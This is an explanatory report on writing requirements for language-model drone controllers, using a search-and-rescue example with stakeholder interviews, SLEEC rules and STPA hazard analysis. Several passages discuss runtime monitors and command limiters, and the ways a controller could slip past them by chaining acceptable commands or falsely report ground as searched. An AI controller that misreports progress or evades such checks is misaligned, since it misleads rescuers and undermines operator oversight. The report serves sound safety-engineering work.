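# Specifying safe behaviour for language-model controllers that take mission-level commands

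## What a mission-level command asks of a language-model controller

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Engineers have begun to connect such models to drones and other robots, so that an operator can give an order in ordinary words and the model works out which commands to send. A *mission-level command* is an order that states a goal and its limits but leaves the steps open, such as "Search the north bank and be back by half past two." An *LLM controller* is a model that chooses the robot's actions in response to such a command, usually by sending commands to a conventional autopilot.

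The main reason to want a language-model controller that takes mission-level commands is a shortage of trained people. The British defence company BAE Systems says in *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) that it is typically much faster to build drones than to train people to control them. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (a UAV, or uncrewed aerial vehicle, is a drone), Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025) count more than a million registered drones in the United States in March 2025 but only 427,335 certified remote pilots. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose ASCEND project builds a mission planner out of LLM agents, adds that a trained expert currently makes every decision in a flight plan, which becomes impractical for thousands of flights.

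The expert's work still has to be done. A person flying a mission keeps track of its progress and the time left without being told to, but someone has to specify that a controller must track the mission's progress and act in time. These requirements are easy to state, but checking whether a given controller meets them is much harder.

### One search, ordered three ways

Suppose a walker is missing and a rescue team has one small drone. To cover the search area, the drone must fly ten parallel legs, each 600 m long and spaced 40 m apart. The landing point is 800 m from the area's entry point and 1,200 m from its farthest point. The drone cruises at 8 m/s, or at 6 m/s in the worst wind, and it must land within 1,800 seconds of launch.

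Researchers have used search and rescue as a natural test for LLM controllers. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) describes an LLM-supported search-and-rescue system for small drones, with limits on the decisions the AI may make. MIT Lincoln Laboratory first conceived ASCEND as a planner for search and rescue.

A pilot could fly the whole search by hand. Each movement of the stick sets the drone's motion for the next moment, and the electronics only keep the aircraft steady. The pilot has to work out everything else: which leg comes next, which patch the trees hid from the camera, whether the wind has picked up, and when to fly back.

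Or a planner could mark the ends of each leg on a map before take-off and upload the list of points (*waypoints*) to the drone. The drone then steers itself, but a person has chosen the route and had a chance to add up the distances and compare the total with the deadline before the flight. Progress is also easy to follow, at least roughly, because the autopilot tracks which waypoint it is flying to.

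The mission-level command doesn't mention legs, spacing, height or wind, or define where the north bank ends. The controller has to work all of that out, then keep track in the air of the ground it has covered and decide whether there is time for another leg. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) gives similar commands as examples, such as "observe the area north of the building". That command is appealing because an operator can say it in a couple of seconds, but its brevity is also why it leaves out so much.

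Many systems have the controller turn the command into a waypoint list, but this only partly reduces the mission to ordinary waypoint flying. No planner has added up the distances on the list unless someone arranged for it. The drone can also reach the end of a leg without having seen the ground beneath it, for example because of fog or a misdirected camera. *Mission progress* means how much of the goal the drone has achieved, measured by results. The number of commands sent or waypoints passed is only a proxy for it.

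### From the sentence to the motors

A chain of separate programs usually connects the operator's command to the drone's propellers. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. The central program, DroneServer, connects any suitable language model to the two most common open-source autopilots.

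The chain starts with the operator, who types the order, or speaks it in systems that convert speech to text. A host program passes the text to the model together with descriptions of 98 *tools*, which are functions that the model may request by name: take off, go to a location, land. The model itself can't move anything. It replies with a request for a tool, the host program passes the request to DroneServer, and the result goes back to the model, which then makes its next request. The loop runs until the model declares the mission complete. (So in this design the word "complete" comes from the same component that an engineer would want to check.)

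The model outputs a structured command, meaning a function name and some values in a fixed format. Ordinary software can inspect this before anything moves, which it can't reliably do with a sentence. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan (2026), in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, have their model write its commands in JSON, a common data format, for much the same reason. DroneServer checks every request, refuses some with a reason and a suggested remedy, and holds critical ones until it receives a confirmation. BAE Systems limits its controller to functions that the vehicle already has, including take-off, land, search and hover. Because search is one of these functions, conventional software makes a good part of the decisions that the model would otherwise make.

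The autopilot then does the flying. Its inner control loops run on the aircraft hundreds of times a second, while the model takes seconds to respond. A slow answer from the model therefore delays the mission but doesn't bring the drone down. If the radio link fails, the autopilot circles or flies home on its own.

A language model can send commands faster than a drone can carry them out. Ramos Silva and Burke had to add a tool for waiting, because without it a model will send "take off" and "go to" in immediate succession and fly the aircraft into the ground. The software has accepted the order to climb, but the drone has not yet gained height. A search raises the same problem over the course of half an hour, and evidence that the search is complete is much harder to interpret than an altitude reading.

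In some systems, the last component in the chain is a *runtime assurance (RTA) monitor*, an independent component that watches the vehicle and overrides the controller before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The idea is older than LLM controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies it to a hypothetical flight test of an aircraft under neural-network control. In *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, Harris (2025) put such a monitor on a small LLM-controlled drone. Even if a monitor keeps a drone out of forbidden airspace, the drone can still search the wrong field.

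Systems differ in how much of this the model decides. Yuan and colleagues define five levels. At Level 1, the model only interprets the instruction, and conventional algorithms do the planning. The model chooses the route at Level 2, chooses the detailed path at Level 3, coordinates the control systems at Level 4, and flies with full autonomy at Level 5. They place their own system at Level 1 because they judge current models too limited for safety-critical flight. Ramos Silva and Burke claim Level 4 for DroneServer, with a human safety pilot standing by. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) are also cautious in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of systems that assign and route fleets of drones. They let the model turn a request into tasks and constraints, but still require specialised modules to guarantee that the plan is physically possible.

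The level at which a model controls a drone affects whether it can track mission progress. Ramos Silva and Burke examined 22 earlier systems that connect LLMs to drones. In 12 of them, the model writes a program or mission file once and has no further role in control. Such a model receives no information after launch, so another component has to track the mission, and the requirement to do so has to apply to that component.

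### Requirements and mission specifications

A *requirement* is a "shall" statement that engineers fix at design time and that holds for every mission. Harris's list for LLM controllers includes "The LLM Controller shall be aware of mission progress." A *mission specification* is a structured record of one mission's goals, limits and deadlines, which the system makes from the operator's command. De Cubber and Doroftei propose a similar record of the task type, places, times and any constraints the operator stated. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trials.

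A mission specification is easy to confuse with a requirement on the controller, but it is worth keeping them separate. In the walker search, "Land within 1,800 seconds of launch" belongs to the mission specification because the figure changes from one search to the next. "The controller shall land the drone by the deadline in the mission specification" is a requirement because it applies to every search. Testers can check a controller against this requirement on hundreds of simulated missions, using the deadline in each mission's specification. If the system mishears "half past two" as "half past three", the drone can meet the requirement and still land an hour late.

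The requirements come from *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who uses, pays for, approves, supervises or may be harmed by the system. For the search drone, they include the operator, the rescue service, the aviation authority, people on the ground under the flight path, and the walker, whom engineers cannot interview. *Elicitation* is the work of finding out what stakeholders need, including needs they would not think to mention. A search coordinator would probably ask for a fast search and a drone that comes back. The coordinator might never mention that a false report of "area searched" can do more damage than no search at all, because this goes without saying among people who have always worked with human searchers. Such a report gives the ground teams a reason to stay away.

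### How far such controllers are in use

On the best available count, few drone developers have fully deployed a project that combines an LLM with a drone. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 survey responses from drone developers in 15 countries. Of these developers, 40.4% (about 21) had started such a project. Only 19.05% of that group (about 4) had fully deployed one, and the other 17 or so were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

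Of the developers who had not started, 54.8% said existing techniques already met the need, 51.6% said current models did not perform well enough, and 45.2% cited security risks. Chen and colleagues also asked how mature the technology was for nine jobs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every job averaged below 3, including understanding a command in natural language (2.89) and generating the control commands (2.51).

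Developers most often use the model to generate control logic or commands, even though they rate this among its least mature uses. Chen and colleagues found 56 working projects or prototypes on GitHub, and the model does this job in 71.43% of them.

The survey is small and its sample is narrow. Chen and colleagues wrote to 802 contributors to drone projects on GitHub and passed the questionnaire to some industry partners, so most respondents are open-source developers and defence contractors are probably rare. The deployment figure may also be out of date already, because the field moves quickly. The difference between 4 deployments and, say, 8 therefore means little.

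In a more recent study, Ramos Silva and Burke ran more than 1,000 simulated flights, and eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of their attempts at six short flying missions. Models from five providers then each flew a mission they had not seen before on two different real quadcopters, and all ten attempts succeeded. Tests on real aircraft are still uncommon. Across the 22 earlier systems, Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of a system with a family of models, and only 9 had involved a real aircraft.

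Long missions went less well. DroneServer completed a 37.8-minute survey flight when a fixed script supervised it instead of a language model. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. Nine trials is a small sample, and the researchers' instrumentation caused some of the failures in the wider study. Still, a half-hour search is much more like the long mission than the short ones.

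Companies have made larger claims with less detail. BAE Systems says it went from concept to live trials in less than nine months, using several inexpensive commercial air and ground vehicles. As far as it knows, it was the first to do so. Its controller takes spoken or typed orders, such as to search an area, and cannot override the vehicles' own collision avoidance. The company gives no success rates, so its statement is evidence that trials took place but little else.

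Demand also comes from the military. In January 2026 the US defence department's Defense Innovation Unit announced up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a fleet of uncrewed vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed one of the bodies behind the challenge, asked for plain language "that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which fairly describes a mission-level command.

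The announcement does not mention language models, but according to a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), at least two successful entries included OpenAI's technology. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm. If so, it is hardly an LLM controller, though a diagram in one of the bids placed it in a box labelled "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machines.

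The same report described a six-month competition, but ten months after the launch its results were still unpublished. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes live tests of the entries and successive rounds that eliminate vendors who fail. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (19 November 2026) reports that the department promised to release the results when the challenge ends.

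## Asking stakeholders what the controller must do

No single person can tell an engineer everything that a search drone's controller must do. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency Incidents* (2022), which covers 114 incidents involving uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS), points out that managing one aircraft often takes several people. Some of those with the most at stake, such as the missing walker, aren't on the team.

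The main methods for finding out what stakeholders need come from work on conventional autopilots, semi-autonomous drones and care robots. Most of the results should also apply to LLM controllers, because a rescue team needs much the same things whatever software chooses the route. The results are less informative about spoken orders, because the drone operators in these studies mostly used maps and menus.

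### What each stakeholder knows

For the walker search, an engineer might start with seven stakeholders and ask each of them about progress and timing separately.

| Stakeholder | What they know about progress | What they know about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which ground the camera really saw, and where trees or fog hid it | How long it takes to check an alert or take over by hand |
| Incident commander, who runs the whole rescue | What the ground teams have covered, and what they will do with a report of "area searched" | When boats or a helicopter will arrive, and why the drone must be back by half past two |
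| Air traffic authority | Whether the drone is holding its height after its radio link has failed | When other aircraft need the airspace |
| Safety assessor, who judges whether the drone may fly | What evidence would back up a progress report | How long a fault can last before someone gets hurt |
| Maintainer | Whether this aircraft's camera and sensors work properly | How fast an old battery drains on a cold day |
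| Missing walker | Whether they have moved, and whether they would wave at a drone or hide from it | How long they can hold out |
| Bystanders | Where people gather under the flight path | When those places are busy |

A river-rescue procedure in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) shows why the timing column matters. A drone detects a possible victim, raises an alert and starts tracking. The operator confirms the find from the picture and notifies the incident commander, who confirms it again and sends the boat. Only the operator and the commander can say how long they need for these confirmations, but if they take four minutes, it hardly matters whether the controller raised the alert in two seconds or ten.

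People rescued on earlier searches, relatives and doctors can represent the walker in interviews. Researchers have also consulted the public directly. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) describes an earlier study that asked emergency callers and Canadian firefighters what they expected and feared from drones that film, communicate and search indoors.

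Stakeholders may also describe the same goal in different terms. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot. The employer could specify the actions (where and how to sweep), the objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or the result (what the floor should look like afterwards). In the walker search, the operator may talk about legs flown and the relatives about finding a person, while the ground teams want to know which ground they can now skip. Mission progress depends on the ground teams' version, so an interviewer who hears only about legs should keep asking.

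### Reconstructing real incidents

People often find it easier to describe a bad day at work than to list their needs. The *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed in 1989 to study how experts decide under pressure, makes use of this. An interview has five steps:

1. The interviewer picks an unusual incident in which the person's experience affected the outcome.
2. The person tells the story with as little interruption as possible.
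3. The two of them draw a timeline and fill in the gaps.
4. They mark the points at which a different action would have changed the outcome.
5. For each of these points, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve and what they knew that helped them decide.

Casale, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *A Method for Eliciting Safety Requirements for Military Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, used the method with 11 people who had three to eight years' experience operating, maintaining, engineering or certifying drones. The researchers chose five scenarios: hazardous conditions such as storms or interference, loss of the radio link, loss of satellite navigation, power failure and mechanical failure. They asked how an expert recognises each problem, what makes it worse, how operators respond and what could have prevented it.

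They then turned each kind of answer into a different kind of requirement. Anything the experts had noticed became something for the drone to monitor or display, and each decision point became a function for the drone to perform. Complicating factors led to backup systems, and the alternatives the experts had considered led to contingency plans. This produced 68 requirements for the aircraft and 51 for its ground station.

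Some of these requirements began as small complaints. Operators said that certain systems sound an alarm when they lose satellite navigation but never show the signal's strength, so nobody is warned before the signal is lost. The list therefore requires the ground station to display signal strength. Maintainers and operators described the vibration, oil temperature and oil pressure that indicate a failing engine. The interviews also showed how air traffic control can help when a drone stops transmitting. If air traffic controllers see the drone hold its height, it has probably only lost its link, but a sudden drop suggests that the power has failed.

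One finding is that operators sometimes redirect a drone on an urgent order before anyone has worked out a safe route home. If the link fails before then, the drone may fly home into high ground. Some drones avoid this by climbing 2,000 feet first, which can put them in the way of other aircraft in controlled airspace. An LLM controller that accepts new missions in mid-flight could also leave the drone without a safe route home, perhaps more often, because a new order takes only a sentence.

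The list is much weaker on progress and timing. None of the 119 requirements sets a limit in seconds or minutes, and one has the aircraft report threats "promptly", which a tester can't check. None has the aircraft or the ground station track how much of the mission is done. The closest is a requirement to keep estimating the remaining flight time.

The choice of scenarios probably explains this, because in all five either equipment fails or conditions turn hostile. A team designing an LLM controller should add incidents in which everything worked and the mission still went wrong, such as someone reporting a field as searched when fog had covered half of it, or a drone starting for home too late. The interviews produced a long list, but Casale and colleagues didn't try a second method on the same drone, so we can't tell whether the interviews found things other methods would have missed.

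### Designing with emergency responders

The critical decision method works best for studying past events, and few rescuers have worked with an LLM-controlled drone. In *co-design*, researchers show future users an early version of a system and revise it with them.

Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame consulted firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, about DroneResponse, a system in which several semi-autonomous drones support a rescue team. In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*, Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues (2020) concentrated on *situational awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They made a set of cards describing six well-known design problems that damage it and three more that they considered important for drone rescue. The cards gave the firefighters a vocabulary for criticising a design, beyond saying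 whether they liked it. Two members of the fire department co-wrote the paper.

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer turned the group's experience into 17 questions for stakeholders. The first two cover what humans and drones need to know about the state of the mission, and when and how they will share it. Others cover when a person should step in, when a drone should explain itself, and which decisions it may make alone. For each of those decisions, the interviewer also asks what information the drone needs and what could limit its freedom, such as an aviation rule or a lack of trust.

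In brainstorming sessions in spring 2019, firefighters described needs that an engineer might not have guessed. They already flew drones by hand, and they wanted thermal maps of burning buildings, especially of the roofs. Hidden fires weaken roofs from below, and many firefighters have been injured when a roof collapsed without warning. The firefighters in the sessions also wanted drones to look for victims through windows and smoke.

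The 17 questions have been tested less than the sessions themselves. Agrawal and colleagues answered them afterwards, using what the firefighters had already told them, and had not yet put them to anyone in a live session. They had also developed most of their example missions themselves, with one local fire department, and other emergency services may have different priorities. In Denmark, *Challenges and Requirements in Multi-Drone Interfaces* (2023) reports three sessions with the emergency services that raised questions about handling several video feeds, arranging screens and communicating within the team.

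Co-design also depends on what stakeholders are shown. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* reports that in most earlier studies, firefighters learned about the drones from descriptions, images or videos. These materials don't let stakeholders experience a drone that answers late or misreports where it has been, so they are likely to say too little about these failures until they have watched a real drone fly. This is one reason to combine interviews with test flights and hazard analysis.

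### From a remark to a requirement

A discussion between Cleland-Huang's group and the US Navy shows how a remark becomes a requirement. Most drones fly home automatically when the battery runs low, and an engineer would normally make this a safety requirement without asking anyone. The discussion was about floating drones that search for a sailor who has fallen overboard. If a drone had found the sailor and no other drone or rescue unit was nearby, it was supposed to stay until its battery ran out, then land on the water and serve as a beacon.

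This remark already proposes a solution, so the next step is to work out the need behind it. Presumably, once a drone has found someone, the rescuers must not lose track of that person. Landing on the water is one way to meet this need, but it only works for a drone that floats.

A first requirement for the walker search could read: "After locating a person, the controller shall keep that person in view until another unit has them in view." The questions from Agrawal and colleagues show that this is incomplete. The controller needs to know where the other units are, which it may not if the radio link is poor, and the operator needs a way to overrule it. Agrawal and colleagues note that a human might have many reasons to switch the automatic return back on.

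The candidate also contradicts an earlier requirement that the controller land the drone by the deadline in the mission specification. The engineer can't resolve this alone. "Be back by half past two" doesn't include the reason for the deadline, so the engineer has to ask the commander. If the deadline is only when the battery runs out, the commander may be happy to lose the drone to keep sight of a living person. But if a helicopter needs the airspace at 2:35, the drone has to leave whatever it has found.

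If the reason is the helicopter, a better version would be: "After locating a person, the controller shall keep that person in view until another unit has them in view, the operator orders the return, or the drone must leave to clear the airspace on time." This is still a candidate, because a tester would need a definition of "in view" and a time limit for the handover, and no one has supplied either.

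### Rules for social, legal and ethical norms

Some needs come from law or common decency and apply to every mission. *SLEEC* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules state these needs in a form that a lawyer can read and a program can check. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the process with the example of a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments.

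The stakeholders start with a broad principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. They choose something concrete to stand in for it, in this case the person's assent, and match it to something the robot can detect, such as a spoken yes or no. Then they write a rule in the basic form "when *this happens* then *do that* within *this time*". The word "unless" introduces exceptions. One of the robot's rules is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes".

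Another rule has the robot call for help within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person doesn't assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes. This can conflict with the smoke alarm rule. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the robot has to call by 12:03. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute, which leaves at least a minute to make the call after any later alarm.

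The same rule fails more seriously when a person is unconscious. They can't assent, so the robot would treat their silence as a refusal and leave them on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues limit the rule to people who are responsive, but the robot then needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. A search drone's "no sighting" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that nobody is there or that the camera saw only fog.

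SLEEC rules suit the "acts in time" requirement because each rule can have its own time limit. They help less with mission progress, because a rule can refer to the share of the area searched only if another component measures that share correctly.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar process, in which experts and stakeholders refine basic rules with exceptions until no conflicts remain. *LEGOS-SLEEC*, by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), gives a clearer picture of how hard it is to reach that point. The researchers gave eight people descriptions of what various systems could do and asked them to write rules. Two were engineers, and the others came from fields such as law, ethics, psychology and medicine. They wrote 233 rules, in which the researchers' software found 40 faults. The faults it looks for include contradictions,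 redundant rules, rule sets that prevent the system from doing its job, and gaps that allow harmful behaviour.

So people without a technical background can write such rules, but they need a program to check them. The first version of the software didn't point out typing errors or undefined terms, so the experts had to guess what was wrong, and it buried the cause of each conflict in irrelevant readings. Kolyakov and colleagues improved it and tested it with four people, who all resolved problems faster than with the old version. The new version also completed words as they typed, which accounts for some of the gain.

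### When stakeholders disagree

Software can find a contradiction between two rules, but people have to decide how to resolve it. Casale and colleagues recommend negotiating with the stakeholders, yet their own list still contains at least one conflict. The aircraft must transmit sensor data continuously, but it must also pause communications in a "Stealth Mode" meant for hostile territory. A human reader will guess that stealth is an exception, but a program that takes both statements literally will report a contradiction. Requiring continuous transmission "unless the aircraft is in Stealth Mode" would have prevented this.

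A rescue can produce a similar clash. Suppose the incident commander wants silence until the drone finds someone, because the radio is busy and every message costs attention. The safety assessor wants a progress report every minute, because without one a stalled search looks just like a search that is going well. As rules, their wishes might read:

- when SearchStarted then not SendReport within 30 minutes unless personSighted
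- when ReportDue then SendReport within 5 seconds

The first report is due after a minute, and if the drone has seen nobody by then, it can't obey both rules. The engineer should record each person's request in their own words, the reason for it, and when the two requests conflict. Here the reasons are almost enough to resolve the conflict. The commander objects to interruptions and the assessor to missing evidence, so the drone can send a report to the operator's screen and the flight log every minute without using the radio.

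This raises a question neither of them had thought of, namely whether the drone should break its silence if it can no longer finish the north bank in time. The commander would probably want to know, since the ground teams could take over the rest, but the engineer should ask. The record should then state the decision, who made it and what would be a reason to revisit it. For example, a rescue service whose operator has no screen to watch would need a different answer.

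Calinescu and colleagues list clashes between values, such as transparency and privacy, among the open problems of their approach. They call for methods to help stakeholders agree on which values come first, and for criteria for deciding when to stop. They consider cancelling the project a legitimate result if stakeholders can't agree on the requirements at all.

### Language models as helpers

Researchers have started to use language models for parts of this work, mostly to help people check rules they have already written. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had a model infer how a system's capabilities relate to one another, which can expose faults that a purely logical check would miss. Non-technical stakeholders then checked whether the inferred relations and the newly found faults were real.

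A more recent tool explains conflicts in plain language. Checking software normally reports a conflict as a sequence of events and clock ticks, which means little to a lawyer. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave this output to a language model, along with the rules and a description of the system. The model described a situation in which the rules clash and suggested two ways to fix them.

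The researchers tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faults planted in a set of rules for either the care robot or a forest-monitoring drone. With the model's help, both groups fixed all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the model, and each fixed only two before time ran out.

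This is encouraging, but the study had only two groups, and both used the model first, so tiredness may have slowed them in the second round. Participants also said that some of the model's suggestions contained syntax errors. More seriously, the researchers counted a fault as fixed once the rules no longer conflicted. Deleting either rule of a conflicting pair achieves that, and removing a rule is one of the fixes the model may suggest. The remaining rules may not match what the stakeholders wanted, and the model can't determine that for them.

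*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes RAVEN, a system that uses a language model during the mission to represent concerns the team may be overlooking. Requirements engineers have long used *personas*, invented but realistic users, to keep different needs in mind while designing. RAVEN has three personas that advise the operator in flight: a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. When something important changes, such as the wind or the battery level, the language model decides which personas are relevant, writes advice from each and condenses it into a short message.

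They refined the system on 15 practice scenarios, then tested it on three new ones from two drone researchers. RAVEN picked plausible personas each time. In one test, a drone was searching for a lost person next to a prison. The Ethical Governor warned against filming the prison but also recommended more sensor sweeps so that no survivor would be missed, which was the closest any of the three came to representing the missing person's interests.

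The advice was less useful in another test, in which a drone had five minutes of battery left and nowhere safe to land. The Safety Controller recommended either hurrying to deliver the payload or landing safely, and left the operator to choose. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang have not yet tried RAVEN with real operators, and say they can't yet claim that operators would find it useful.

RAVEN also can't replace the interviews, because its personas come from published standards and regulations, not conversations with stakeholders. The personas can remind an operator of a privacy rule, but their sources don't include the four minutes this commander needs to confirm a find. No model interviewed anyone in these three projects, so their results don't show whether a model could get that kind of detail from stakeholders.

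The personas can also disagree. In one scenario, the Ethical Governor advised switching the cameras off to protect privacy, while the Regulatory Auditor advised keeping them recording as evidence of compliance. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see this disagreement as a strength because it shows the operator that both concerns are legitimate. But engineers could have foreseen the conflict and settled it with the stakeholders before the flight, when they would have had far more time to think than an operator in the middle of a search.

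## Finding requirements through hazard analysis and test flights

When stakeholders have no relevant experience to describe in interviews, engineers can use hazard analysis to work out how an LLM controller's commands could cause harm. They can also test-fly the controller with a safeguard in place and observe its behaviour. The best examples of hazard analysis come from aircraft controlled by other kinds of neural network. The main example of test flights with an LLM controller is Harris's project, but little information about it is public.

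### Hazard analysis in four steps

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system command and inform one another. It covers accidents in which every component works as its designers intended, as well as the component failures that many other methods concentrate on. Accidents without a component failure matter here because a language model can send a well-formed command at the wrong moment.

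The analyst first lists *losses*, meaning outcomes the stakeholders can't accept, and *hazards*, meaning system states that can lead to a loss. In the walker search, one loss is that the drone injures somebody, and another is that the walker lies undiscovered on ground the team has crossed off. The matching hazards might be "the drone is in airspace a helicopter needs" and "the team believes that unseen ground has been searched".

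The losses chosen at the start of a hazard analysis limit which hazards and requirements it can identify. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists five losses for a proposed flight test: injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Because of the fifth loss, the analysis includes the hazard that the aircraft does not carry out its planned operations. Without a loss of this kind, a drone could meet every requirement by staying on the ground.

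Next, the analyst draws the *control structure*, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. The incident commander directs the operator, the operator instructs the LLM controller, the controller commands the autopilot, and the autopilot drives the motors. Each acts on a *process model*, a current picture of what it controls. A pilot keeps this picture in their head, while an LLM controller's picture is mostly the text of its conversation so far, including the commands it has sent and the software's replies. If the software only replies "command accepted", the controller has no information about what the drone did.

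In the third step, the analyst asks how each command in the drawing could lead to a hazard. This produces a list of *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

Finally, the analyst works out *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might do such a thing, and writes requirements to prevent them. Bowers and Thomas give a teaching example in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, based on a naval drone that lands on aircraft carriers. The drone aborts its landing even though it is too low on fuel. Its software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and the estimate is too high.

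A human operator could force the landing. But the operator has heard that the wind on the surface is fine and expects the drone to land, so the override comes late. If the operator just requests another landing, the software will abort that one too. Nothing has broken, and the obvious fixes are to provide better information by measuring the wind where the drone will land and warning the operator before an abort.

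### Four ways to get "return home" wrong

Applied to the walker search, the four types produce entries like these:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for "return home" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller never sends the command, and the battery runs out over the river. |
| Given in the wrong situation | The controller sends it while the drone is the only unit with the walker in view. |
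| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone is at the farthest point in the worst wind, and the controller sends the command 1,650 seconds after launch. |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The controller sends it, then replaces it with "fly leg 7" before the drone has landed. |

The "too late" entry leads to a timing requirement. From the farthest point, the drone takes 200 seconds to fly the 1,200 m home at 6 m/s. If it sets off after 1,650 seconds, it lands at 1,850 seconds, 50 seconds past the deadline. A first requirement could be: "The controller shall command the return while the time left is at least the time needed to fly home from the drone's position in the worst wind." To meet it, the controller needs the time, the drone's position and a cautious figure for the wind. The requirement does not yet allow for the seconds that a language model takes to answer.

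A return home would be "stopped too soon" if the model sent the drone on another task before it had landed. This could happen if the software replied that the autopilot had accepted the "return home" command and the model treated that reply as confirmation of arrival. The resulting requirement is: "The controller shall treat the return as complete only when the drone's sensors show that it has landed."

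The same type applies to the search itself. If the controller ends a leg early because of fog, it leaves a strip of ground unseen. It may still count the leg as flown, unless a requirement makes it check what the camera covered.

### What STPA found in neural-network aircraft

In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, a neural network would steer a *wingman* aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. An RTA monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. A second system would monitor limits such as speed, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

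Hobbs and colleagues considered late signals at almost every link. The network's commands could arrive late if it fell out of step with the other components, so the network, the airframe and the monitor must share a clock. The monitor could be late if a calculation overran its time slot, so it must be able to finish within part of the slot. The wingman must tolerate small delays in the lead aircraft's position reports. A distracted safety pilot might intervene too late, so pilots should end the test if they lose concentration or lose sight of the other aircraft for too long.

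The time-slot requirement applies better to an LLM controller than the shared clock does. A neural network of this kind produces a command at every fixed time step, so drifting out of step is a danger. An accurate clock doesn't help a language model much, because the model's response time varies. The search drone needs a limit on that response time and a rule for what happens when the model exceeds it.

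Hobbs and colleagues have such a rule for their monitor. If no new command arrives, the monitor uses the last one, and if there has never been one, it assumes that the aircraft should hold its current manoeuvre. On the search drone, the last command might be "fly to the end of leg 6". The drone would get there and hover safely, but hovering would leave less time for the remaining legs.

The analysis also showed that if the test crew needs to move the boundary of the permitted area in mid-flight, the aircraft may already be too close to the new boundary to avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues decided to check for this at the crew's interface, before the new boundary reaches the monitor. An operator who brings a search drone's deadline forward needs a similar check, since the drone may already be too far out to meet the new deadline.

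None of the timing requirements contains a number. Hobbs and colleagues leave the monitor's operating frequency and delay tolerance to later design work, and they describe the requirements in their appendix as being at an early research stage. An analyst can use STPA to show where a system needs a time limit, but the value has to come from another source, such as interviews or measurements.

Bowers and Thomas describe a hazard analysis done before a July 2023 flight test of the XQ-58A, in which machine-learning agents flew a drone of the largest US military class for the first time. The team spent 11 days on the analysis, which used STPA, over three sessions that included training. They treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough.

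The safeguards were effective but had gaps. One was in the *command limiters*, which cut each of the agent's commands down to a permitted size. They didn't account for combinations of commands or what had come before, so the agent could swing the controls back and forth in ever larger movements within the limits. An LLM controller can cause a similar problem by repeatedly requesting "fly one more leg". Each request is reasonable by itself, but software that checks requests one at a time won't detect that together they use up the time needed to get home.

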